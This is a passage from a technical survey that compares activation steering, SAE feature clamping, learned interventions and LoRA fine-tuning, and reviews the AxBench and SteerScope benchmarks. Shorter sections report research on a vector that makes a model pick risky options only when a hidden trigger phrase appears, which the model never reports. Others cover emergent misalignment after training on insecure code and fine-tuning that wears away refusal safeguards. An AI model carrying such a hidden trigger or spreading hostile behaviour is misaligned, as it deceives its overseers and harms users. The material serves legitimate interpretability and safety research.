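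*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. One input feature, at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, is active on the word "primary". When it was turned up to high strength, the model repeated "school", as if it had just read the word "primary", rather than writing about primary things. Turning up a feature for "hair" at layer 22 had the effect an operator would want, producing a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

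To find output features, Arad and colleagues compute an output score for each one:

1. Multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, after the usual normalisation, and list the 20 tokens with the highest logits. These are the tokens that the feature should promote.
2. Run the model once on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up by a factor of 10.
3. Find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest in the model's predictions, and note its rank $r$ and probability $p$.

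With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score is then approximately

$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The full definition subtracts the same quantity computed without steering, but that quantity is close to zero on a neutral prompt. When a token ranks near the top of a large vocabulary, the bracketed term is almost 1, so the score is approximately the token's probability. The "hair" feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature scored 0.000005.

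The score needs one forward pass per feature and no examples of the concept. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled. As they raised the threshold to 0.9, the average number of promoted tokens per steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. That test is partly circular because it counts the same 20 tokens that the score uses, but filtering also raised the ratings from AxBench's judge. Filtering does not help an operator whose concept has no feature above the threshold.

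High output scores were mostly found in the last third of the layers. Middle layers scored low on both measures, even though Templeton and colleagues steered Claude at the middle layer and steering vectors usually work best around there. This is likely because the output score measures only the effect on the next token. A feature that changes how a model interprets code, or how honest its answer is, may not immediately make any particular word more likely.

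In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models to see whether those with more accurate labels also steered better. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They then turned up one feature at a time, measured the average log-probability of the model's top few next tokens, and selected the features that changed it most in either direction. This rule does not depend on which tokens changed, yet it improved steering scores by 53% on average over selection by output score. Among the selected features, interpretability no longer predicted steering. This is some evidence against the view that SAE features are good controls because their labels are readable.

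Better labels may still help. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the model-written labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They treated a feature as predicting a tag for a post when the share of the post's tokens on which it was active passed a threshold. They scored every feature-tag pair on false alarms and missed posts, adjusting the scores so that common and rare tags were comparable. After dropping tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, they kept the 50 best pairs. They chose a clamp value for each feature, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25.

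The selected features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA on several forums, though less well than prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so labels based only on what activates a feature were enough to find features that also produce the concept. This counts against the claim by Arad and colleagues that input activity has little predictive value, and suggests that some of the trouble with SAE steering may come from poor labels. But the procedure needs a large labelled dataset, which removes much of the advantage over steering vectors, and it selects the concepts that the dictionary represents best. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

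Choosing only the best feature can also be a mistake, because larger dictionaries split concepts into more features. The smallest Claude SAE had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking only the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal, and that including split features like these can improve the selection.

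### What the dictionary leaves out

An operator can only clamp a feature that the SAE has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training data. The researchers estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features, but 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working features. An operator could sometimes combine broader features to pick out a missing concept. Otherwise, the operator would have to collect examples and compute a steering vector.

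The features an SAE learns depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. The findings of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make this less worrying for steering. The features that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the others mostly respond to rare surface forms of words and have little effect individually. An operator could therefore reasonably prefer features that appear in more than one training run, if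 a second run is available.

Many features also represent something simpler than a concept. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) shows that many features in one public set of SAEs mainly reflect which token the model has just read, and attributes this partly to the uneven frequency of tokens in the training data. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) finds that in GPT-2 Small, 91% of the features active on only one word and its variants are in the earliest layer. The problem is therefore probably smaller in the middle layers, where people usually steer. Removing such a feature could destroy the model's prediction of its word with one family of SAEs, but with another family the model recovered almost at once.

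Feature labels can mislead operators. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested features on the same sentences in English and in Serbian, which has two alphabets. The sets of active features overlapped substantially across languages and scripts, which suggests that the features encode meaning. However, labels could fail systematically on the less represented language and script, and an operator could not tell this from a label's wording.

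Larger dictionaries would fill some of these gaps, but Templeton and colleagues think they have probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet has. Finding the rest at every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model.

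## The case for training the behaviour into the weights

To steer a model, an operator uses saved activations or feature labels to pick a direction, adds it to the model's activations, and only then sees what the model writes. Supporters of fine-tuning prefer to start from the responses they want and let gradient descent find an internal change that makes those responses likely.

Suppose a company wants its model to refuse to write malware but to keep explaining how malware works. A fixed steering vector pushes the model towards refusing both kinds of request. Training data can pair requests to write malware with refusals and requests to explain it with full answers, so gradient descent favours a change that affects only the requests to write it. That change can involve every layer. The company can also add examples of other abilities it wants to preserve, such as arithmetic or ordinary conversation.

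### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts $x$ with desired responses $y$ and adjusts the weights to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Gradient descent raises this sum in small steps. If the probability of a desired token rises from 0.2 to 0.5, its logarithm rises from −1.61 to −0.69. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on only the 72 responses per concept that contained the concept.

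Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a complete new copy of the model for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a cheaper alternative. They freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it. For an input $x$, the output becomes

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

$W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$. The developer chooses a small number for the rank $r$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model's behaviour.

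*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension and 8 as a typical rank. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes when they used a rank of 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer.

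LoRA's saving led to little loss of accuracy in the paper's tests. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the small model RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. But most of these tasks only require the model to choose a label, so the scores are weak evidence of how well LoRA can change a disposition such as flattery.

The simplest case, $r = 1$, shows how LoRA differs from a steering vector. Let $B$ be the vector (3, −1) and $A$ the row (1, 0). For the input (2, 5), $Ax$ is 2 and LoRA adds (6, −2). For the input (0, 5), $Ax$ is 0 and LoRA adds nothing. Like a steering vector, rank-1 LoRA adds a fixed direction, but the input determines how much of it. At higher ranks, LoRA can add several directions, and the input determines the amount of each separately.

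### Training the edit and freezing the model

Learned interventions, such as the supervised steering vector in AxBench, lie between steering and fine-tuning because they use gradient descent to learn the edit but leave the model's weights frozen. The table shows how five of them change an activation $h$.

| Method | Edited activation | What sets the size of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised steering vector | $h + w$ | The learned length of $w$, which an operator can rescale |
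| ReFT-r1 | $h + m w$ | In training, how strongly the text matches $w$; in use, the operator |
| LoReFT | $h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$ | The gap between the activation's current and target coordinates |
| RePS vector | $h + \alpha w + c$ | A randomly drawn $\alpha$ in training; in use, the operator |
| Prompt steering replacement | $h + \alpha \lambda(h) z$ | A learned gate $\lambda$, multiplied by the operator's $\alpha$ |

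ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, trains one direction, $w$, to both detect a concept and produce it. It takes the dot product of $w$ with each token's activation, replaces negative results with zero, and averages the $k$ highest. It then multiplies $w$ by this average and adds the result to every token's activation. For example, if $k$ is 2 and the highest values are 6 and 4, it adds $5w$. A penalty on the remaining values encourages $w$ to respond to only a few tokens.

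*ReFT* (2024) introduced low-rank linear subspace representation fine-tuning (LoReFT), which edits an activation $h$ along $r$ orthogonal directions, the rows of a matrix $R$. The product $Rh$ gives the activation's coordinates along these directions. LoReFT replaces them with learned target coordinates, $Wh + b$, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Because $W$ is learned, the target can vary with context. If $W$ were zero, the target would be the same for every input, and LoReFT would resemble clamping.

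LoReFT edits only a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the computation it adds does not grow with the prompt's length. It used 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA in *ReFT*'s experiments. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) counts about 33,000 trained parameters for a rank-4 LoReFT edit to a 4,096-number activation, which is still more than the 4,097 for a steering vector with a bias.

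Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, changed what the training rewards. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses pairs of responses to the same instruction: $y^c$ contains the concept and $y$ does not. With the vector added, training increases

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x)$$

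where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The weight $\beta$ is larger when the unedited model finds the concept response unlikely. A second term trains the reverse case. It removes any positive component of the activation along $w$ and rewards the ordinary response, so the same vector can also suppress the concept.

An earlier preference method, BiPO, measured each response's probability relative to the unedited model. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this keeps the edited model too close to its old behaviour, when steering is often meant to produce something the model would almost never write. They also choose the steering strength at random at each training step, so that the vector works across a range of strengths. On the larger Gemma 3 models, the single vector outscored both LoRA and LoReFT, which are more flexible edits, though Wu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a longer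 search for training settings might have helped those two.

### Learning from what a prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat prompting as a kind of activation steering. They have a model answer a question with an added instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. They then run the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtract the resulting activations from the original ones. The differences show what the instruction contributed at each token. The instruction had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, whereas a constant steering vector is the same at every token.

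Their replacement for the prompt therefore includes a gate:

$$\lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

A token receives no edit if $w \cdot h + b$ is −1, and an edit of $3\alpha z$ if it is 3. Gradient descent trains $w$, $b$ and the direction $z$ together, either to reproduce the prompted activations or to make the prompted response likely. Heyman and Vandeputte train only on prompted responses that showed the trait and stayed coherent, so the method may outperform the prompt it imitates.

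On Llama 3.2 3B, at the same level of coherence, the average trait rating was 46 out of 100 with a difference-of-means vector, 79 with a trained constant vector, and 91 when the gate was added. Most of the gain came from training the vector, but the gate also helped. The gated method did not replace every prompt. For several formatting instructions, a single direction per layer could barely reproduce the activations.

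They also measured how closely constant steering at one layer matches prompting. At that layer, the edited activations were further from the prompted ones than unedited activations were. The edited activations moved closer to the prompted ones in later layers, which suggests that those layers partly correct a crude edit.

### When a weight change is a vector

*Why Steering Works* (2026) treats steering as a special case of updating a model's parameters, closely related to LoRA, because an operator can store a constant steering vector in a layer's bias terms. Training the vector by gradient descent amounts to training only one bias.

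*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained only bias vectors to improve mathematical reasoning. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of showing it what to write. The vectors came close to full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, and sometimes beat it. LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases. One explanation is that the models already had most of the skill and the vectors made them use it.

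Evidence from image and video generators fits this explanation. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that trained vectors recovered 112% of the gain from reinforcement learning in one video model, compared with 70% for a LoRA of the same size. The vectors did worse when supervised fine-tuning had taught a model to draw six fictional people it had never seen. They recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, less than a LoRA of the same size. This supports Turner and colleagues' doubt about teaching new skills with a vector, although language models may differ.

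Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, show how to convert a fine-tuned change into a vector. They take a trained LoRA change $\Delta W$ and apply it at strength $s$, so the weights are $W_0 + s\Delta W$. At $s = 0$ this is the original model and at $s = 1$ the fine-tuned one. For small $s$, an activation changes approximately in proportion:

$$h(x, s) \approx h(x, 0) + s \, \frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x, 0)$$

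The derivative is a direction in activation space, but it depends on the prompt $x$. Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts to get one steering vector. If two prompts give (3, −1) and (1, 1), the average is (2, 0), which matches neither. The conversion therefore loses accuracy when the fine-tuned change varies with the prompt. It also loses accuracy when the response to $s$ is nonlinear, and their bound on that error grows with the square of $s$. They report that these vectors control behaviours, alone and in combination, more accurately than existing steering methods, but the operator still has to train a LoRA first.

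Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, studied edits that can depend on the activation being edited. They found that small changes to weights and to activations have nearly the same mathematical form, and that the best place for an edit is after a whole layer, where it acts on the full residual stream. Edits trained there came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average, with 0.04% as many trained parameters.

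Fine-tuning can still make some changes that an edit after the layer cannot. A layer's output is roughly $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is the incoming stream and $F(x)$ is the feed-forward contribution. Fine-tuning can double $F(x)$ and leave $x$ unchanged. An edit after the layer acts on the sum, so it cannot separate the two if they lie along the same direction. Adila and colleagues found that training both weights and edits did up to 3.8% better than training either alone, provided they stopped the two from learning the same change.

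### What narrow fine-tuning learns

Fine-tuning can do more than add a vector, but it does not have to. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn something that is never stated in their training data. In one task, the training data gave distances from "City 12345" to real cities, and the fine-tuned model could then name the hidden city. In another, the model learned to choose risky options and could then describe itself as risk-seeking.

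In one experiment, LoRA was trained on one layer of Gemma 3 12B, and the vector it added was recorded at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For nearly every pair of tokens, the two vectors lay along almost the same line. LoRA could have added a vector in a different direction at each token, but it had mostly learned one direction.

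Applying an average of these vectors without LoRA reproduced some of the behaviour, but less reliably. When Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a vector from scratch, it did as well as LoRA or better on the tasks where LoRA worked. On the city task and a similar one about unnamed functions, LoRA generalised very poorly when applied to every layer and much better when applied to one, probably because the single-layer version overfitted less.

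The researchers trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Although they added the vector for every prompt, it worked almost perfectly on new examples of the training task. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes what the final token attends to, so it has an effect only when the trigger is present. The result weakens the claim that context-dependent behaviour requires changing the weights, since a constant edit can also produce it. However, neither LoRA nor the vector got the model to report that it had a trigger.

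These results also weaken the case for difference-of-means vectors. For the unnamed functions, the obvious direction is the model's average activation on a function's real description minus its activation on the codename. The trained vectors pointed in very different directions from this one, and differed again when retrained from another random start. Evidently several directions can work, and comparing average activations finds only one of them. Training may therefore help mainly because it searches for a direction that has the desired effect, even when the final edit is just a steering vector.

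Fine-tuning on varied data may be much less like adding a vector than fine-tuning on a narrow task is. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after narrow fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the activations produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data, in models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed this effect, which the paper suggests is a form of overfitting.

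### The side effects of fine-tuning

The fine-tuning objective measures only how likely the model is to produce the responses in the training set. If a weight change makes those responses more likely but makes the model worse at arithmetic, the objective still improves. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Adding examples of those abilities to the training set makes the objective penalize losing them, but a developer has to know which abilities to include.

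Refusals are vulnerable for the same reason. After a model's main training, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests. Heyman and Vandeputte warn that later fine-tuning for an ordinary task can inadvertently override those safeguards. The new data need not contain anything harmful, so checking it is not enough, and the developer has to test the model's refusals again.

A surprising side effect of fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the best-known example, researchers trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which a developer who tested only the code would have missed.

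The resemblance between fine-tuning and steering may explain why training on insecure code changes behaviour well beyond code. The effect would spread this way if the easiest way to make insecure code more likely is to move every activation towards a general "bad behaviour" direction. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends the single-vector test to models fine-tuned on insecure code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) runs the same prompts through a model before and after narrow fine-tuning, averages the differences in activations, and adds the resulting vector to a model. As its title states, steering can also induce emergent misalignment. This side effect is therefore not a clear reason to prefer steering, since a vector taken from a badly behaved model can cause the same broad change.

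### Persona vectors and steering during training

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits. They can correct a fine-tuned model or change what fine-tuning teaches it. An automated pipeline produces one from a description of the trait in words, such as "sycophantic". Heyman and Vandeputte, who reuse the pipeline, describe its main steps:

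1. A language model writes 20 questions for building the vector and 20 for testing it, along with five instructions that encourage the trait and five that encourage its opposite.
2. The pipeline combines every instruction with every question, which gives 100 prompts for the trait and 100 against it.
3. The target model writes ten responses to each prompt, for 1,000 responses of each kind.
4. A judge model rates how strongly each response shows the trait, so that responses that did not follow their instruction can be dropped.

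The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' means at the layer where steering has the strongest effect. The pipeline depends on the target model acting out the trait when asked.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two ways to use the vector against unwanted effects of fine-tuning. An operator can subtract the vector whenever the trained model runs, or a developer can add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Adding the vector for a bad trait helps prevent that trait because gradient descent changes the weights to reduce whatever error remains. Suppose fitting the training data would normally move the model's activations by 3 units along the "evil" direction. If the developer supplies those 3 units, the weights don't need to change to produce that shift. Removing the vector then leaves the model close to where it started on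 that trait, but it keeps the other things it learned.

Steering after training edits the activations on every request, so any capability loss the vector causes at that strength continues for as long as the vector is applied. Steering during training leaves no edit in place when people use the model, although fine-tuning can still damage other abilities. Steering during training also requires the developer to predict which traits the data will encourage, whereas an operator who subtracts the vector afterwards can wait until a problem appears.

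## Does training-free control match prompting and fine-tuning?

In the largest comparisons so far, training-free control falls well short of both prompting and fine-tuning. Difference-of-means vectors and SAE features are far worse than a written instruction at getting a model to work a concept into its answers. Learned interventions do much better, and the best now rival prompting. Most of this evidence comes from two benchmarks, AxBench (2025) and SteerScope (October 2026).

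### AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested every method on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, at two layers in each. To make training data for each concept, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini decide whether the concept suited text, code or mathematics, and then answer 72 instructions of that kind while working the concept in. The contrasting examples, which were the same for every concept, were 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model itself. Because different models wrote the two sets, a difference of means computed from them includes some of the difference in style between GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, as well as the concept.

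For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction for each concept, which came before the user's request in the Gemma model's input. For each concept, the test used ten ordinary user requests from the AlpacaEval dataset, five for choosing the steering strength and five for scoring.

The table gives the overall scores, which run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
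|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, added | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but Wu and colleagues could afford to run it only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.

A response that earns any marks scores at least 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at most 24% of responses steered with a difference of means earned marks. The limit for SAE features is 17%. With prompting, at least 44% of responses earned marks. Prompting also gained most from the larger model, while the difference-of-means score did not change. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives no reason to expect steering to catch up with prompting as models grow.

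Training a vector by gradient descent does not guarantee a better one, because the result depends heavily on what the training rewards. The supervised steering vector averaged only 0.026. The RePS vector differs from it mainly in how it is trained, yet in SteerScope's later English tests on the 9B model, RePS raised the overall score by 0.88, compared with 0.06 for the supervised vector.

When Wu and colleagues clamped the SAE features instead of adding their directions, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088. Clamping did better on the larger model (about 0.12) than on the smaller one (about 0.06). The drop from addition to clamping is puzzling because the two edits are identical on any token where the feature is inactive. Clamping weakens features that are already very active, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because Wu and colleagues also tried a version that only raises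 a feature's value, and it scored 0.090. They also found it odd that very weak clamping had much the same effect as very strong clamping. The gap may come from implementation details, so it is weak evidence against clamping in general.

### Was the test fair to sparse autoencoders?

The low SAE scores drew three objections: the concept labels were poor, the features were badly chosen, and every feature had to use the same strength.

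The objection about labels is a good one. AxBench checks whether turning up an SAE feature produces what the feature's automatic label describes, so the SAE fails if the label is wrong. Other methods don't have this problem, because their training examples contain what the label describes. The SAEs for the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, had a further handicap, since their developers trained them on the base version rather than the instruction-tuned version that AxBench steers.

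Jørgensen and Hansen object that Wu and colleagues used one strength across all features. This appears to be mistaken, because Wu and colleagues state that they selected the strength separately for every concept. A milder version of the objection is valid, because each choice in AxBench was based on five requests. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 requests per feature and averaged over repeated splits of them, which gives a steadier choice.

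Jørgensen and Hansen's features came close to LoRA on several forums, but not to prompting. The comparison with LoRA is loose because they took its score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on their own labels. Those labels were simple topics such as "baseball", and prompting scored higher on them than it did in AxBench, so LoRA might have too.

Easier labels don't explain the whole gain. On the concept rating alone, Jørgensen and Hansen's features scored almost as high as prompting, while randomly chosen features with their original labels scored far lower. The selection procedure evidently finds features that produce what their labels describe. It may not work for every model, since Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

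Arad and colleagues addressed the objection that the features were badly chosen. They kept AxBench's concepts and labels for the 9B model but dropped features with low output scores, which measure how strongly a feature promotes its own tokens. The table shows the results.

| SAE features on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
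| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly right relative to AxBench's published score. But the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. The rest of the improvement comes from differences in how they ran the test. They suggest different instructions or an unstable judge could be responsible, and they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini.

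They also combined the ratings in a different order. AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages over responses. Arad and colleagues average each rating over the responses first and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one response out of five contains the concept and all five are fluent and relevant. AxBench's method gives scores of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. The other method gives a concept rating of 0.4 and ratings of 2 for the rest, so the score is

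$$\frac{3}{1/0.4 + 1/2 + 1/2} \approx 0.86$$

Averaging first never gives a lower score and often gives a much higher one, so the filtered SAE scores are not directly comparable with AxBench's scores for LoRA (0.602 and 0.580 at these layers) or ReFT-r1 (0.630 and 0.401). The filter also removes the concepts with the weakest features from the SAE average, while the averages for the other methods include all concepts.

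Selecting better features clearly helps, and AxBench probably understated how well a well-chosen feature can steer a model. But neither study shows SAE features matching LoRA on the same concepts under the same scoring, and prompting outperforms SAE features in both.

### SteerScope

AxBench's three ratings don't measure most side effects. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope to measure many more of them, using the same two Gemma models and 500 concepts of the same kind. Of the 23 methods they tested, 19 edit activations, and the other four are LoRA, full fine-tuning and two forms of prompting.

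SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures efficacy, using AxBench's concept rating. Eleven cover side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The remaining three measure how well the steering transfers to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much the result depends on which examples are used.

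To compare methods, Yang and colleagues combine the eleven side effects into one number. For metric $j$, let $L_j$ be how much worse the steered model does than the unsteered one, and $R_j$ the metric's full range. The composite is

$$\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{L_j}{R_j}$$

A drop in fluency from 1.8 to 1.6 on the 0-to-2 scale adds 0.1 to the sum, as does a ten-point drop in accuracy on a knowledge test. A composite of 0.1 means the metrics worsened by a tenth of their range on average.

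Yang and colleagues ran most adjustable methods at 14 strengths and plotted efficacy against the composite. For most of these methods, side effects grew with efficacy. On both models, no activation method achieved higher efficacy than the main prompting baseline without larger side effects.

The strongest activation method, Heyman and Vandeputte's gated replacement for prompts applied at every layer, beat prompting on both the concept rating and AxBench's overall score. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. An operator who needs a stronger effect than a prompt gives can use this method, but AxBench does not fully measure its side effects.

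To test whether the conclusion depends on giving all eleven side effects equal weight, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat prompting on both efficacy and side effects. When every set of weights was equally likely, prompting remained unbeaten in over 99.8% of draws on each model. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a method that beats prompting on both efficacy and those side effects.

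Learned interventions generally offered better trade-offs than directions computed from activations or taken from SAEs. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because gradient descent gives learned interventions feedback from the task, while computed directions have no constraint on what else they change. The table shows the difference in trade-offs for English requests on Gemma 2 9B, with each method at its best single strength. All changes are in points on scales from 0 to 2.

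| Method | Concept rating gained | Instruction rating lost | Fluency rating lost | Overall score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated prompt replacement, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Prompting, with a prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Prompting, with one fixed template | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| RePS vector | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
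| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

These figures cover 50 concepts, except those for full fine-tuning, which cover 15. The difference of means lost almost as much on the instruction rating as it gained on the concept rating, and the SAE feature lost more than it gained.

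Differences in writing style in the training data probably weren't the main reason difference of means scored poorly in AxBench. SteerScope removed those differences by having the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write both responses in each pair to the same instruction. The method still scored only 0.35 on the larger model, close to its 0.32 at the same layer in AxBench.

SteerScope's choice of layer does put difference-of-means vectors at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues applied single-layer methods at layer 20 in both models, to match earlier work on several learned methods. Layer 20 is about halfway through the larger model but 77% of the way through the smaller one, which is later than where these vectors usually work best. In AxBench, difference-of-means vectors scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20.

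### Data needs and other languages

A difference of means needs fewer examples than most learned methods. Yang and colleagues cut the training data from 144 examples per concept to as few as 6, and on the larger model the difference of means kept a relatively large share of its effect. LoRA, ReFT-r1 and the gated prompt replacement needed more data to approach their full effect. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept, also did well with little data, but that network had already been trained on many other concepts.

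Keeping most of a small effect is only a modest advantage. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, these were the average gains in overall score:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| Gated prompt replacement, all layers | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The difference of means beat LoRA on the larger model when data was scarce, but it had almost no effect on the smaller model. Even on the larger model, the gated method and LoReFT did much better than the difference of means with the same 24 examples. Prompting needs no examples, only a description of the concept and a language model to write the prompt.

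Yang and colleagues also tested methods trained on English with requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, prompting kept all of its gain in overall score, LoRA and the gated method each kept 92%, LoReFT kept 79%, and the difference of means kept 46%. The difference-of-means vector still inserted the concept about as often as in English, but the surrounding text got worse. The loss on the instruction rating rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss in fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. On the larger model, the difference of means kept 88% of its gain, so some of the weakness may come from the smaller model or the late layer.

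### How far the scores can be trusted

In both benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini rates responses for concept, instruction and fluency. Wu and colleagues had five people each rate 30 steered responses. The five people's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini therefore agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, but that agreement is only moderate.

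The judge's random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of responses, but a consistent preference for one kind of method would not. The judge can be strict about whether a response expresses a concept. Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a feature for ornithology and asked the model about Walt Disney. It described him as a plain, mousy bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, and the judge gave this a concept rating of 0. Such errors probably lower steering's scores more than prompting's, because a prompted model is more likely to mention the concept by name. In a small trial with Danish students, Jørgensen and Hansen found that people sometimes gave higher ratings than the judge, but found no clear evidence that the judge favours particular methods.

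In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the prompts and the training responses, so it may have favoured text that followed its own instructions when judging. This is less of a concern in SteerScope, where DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the text and prompting still performed well.

Both benchmarks use only two small models from one family, released in 2024, so it is unclear whether the same ranking holds for much larger models. They also test only whether a method can insert a topic into up to 128 tokens of text, not whether it can change a model's disposition.

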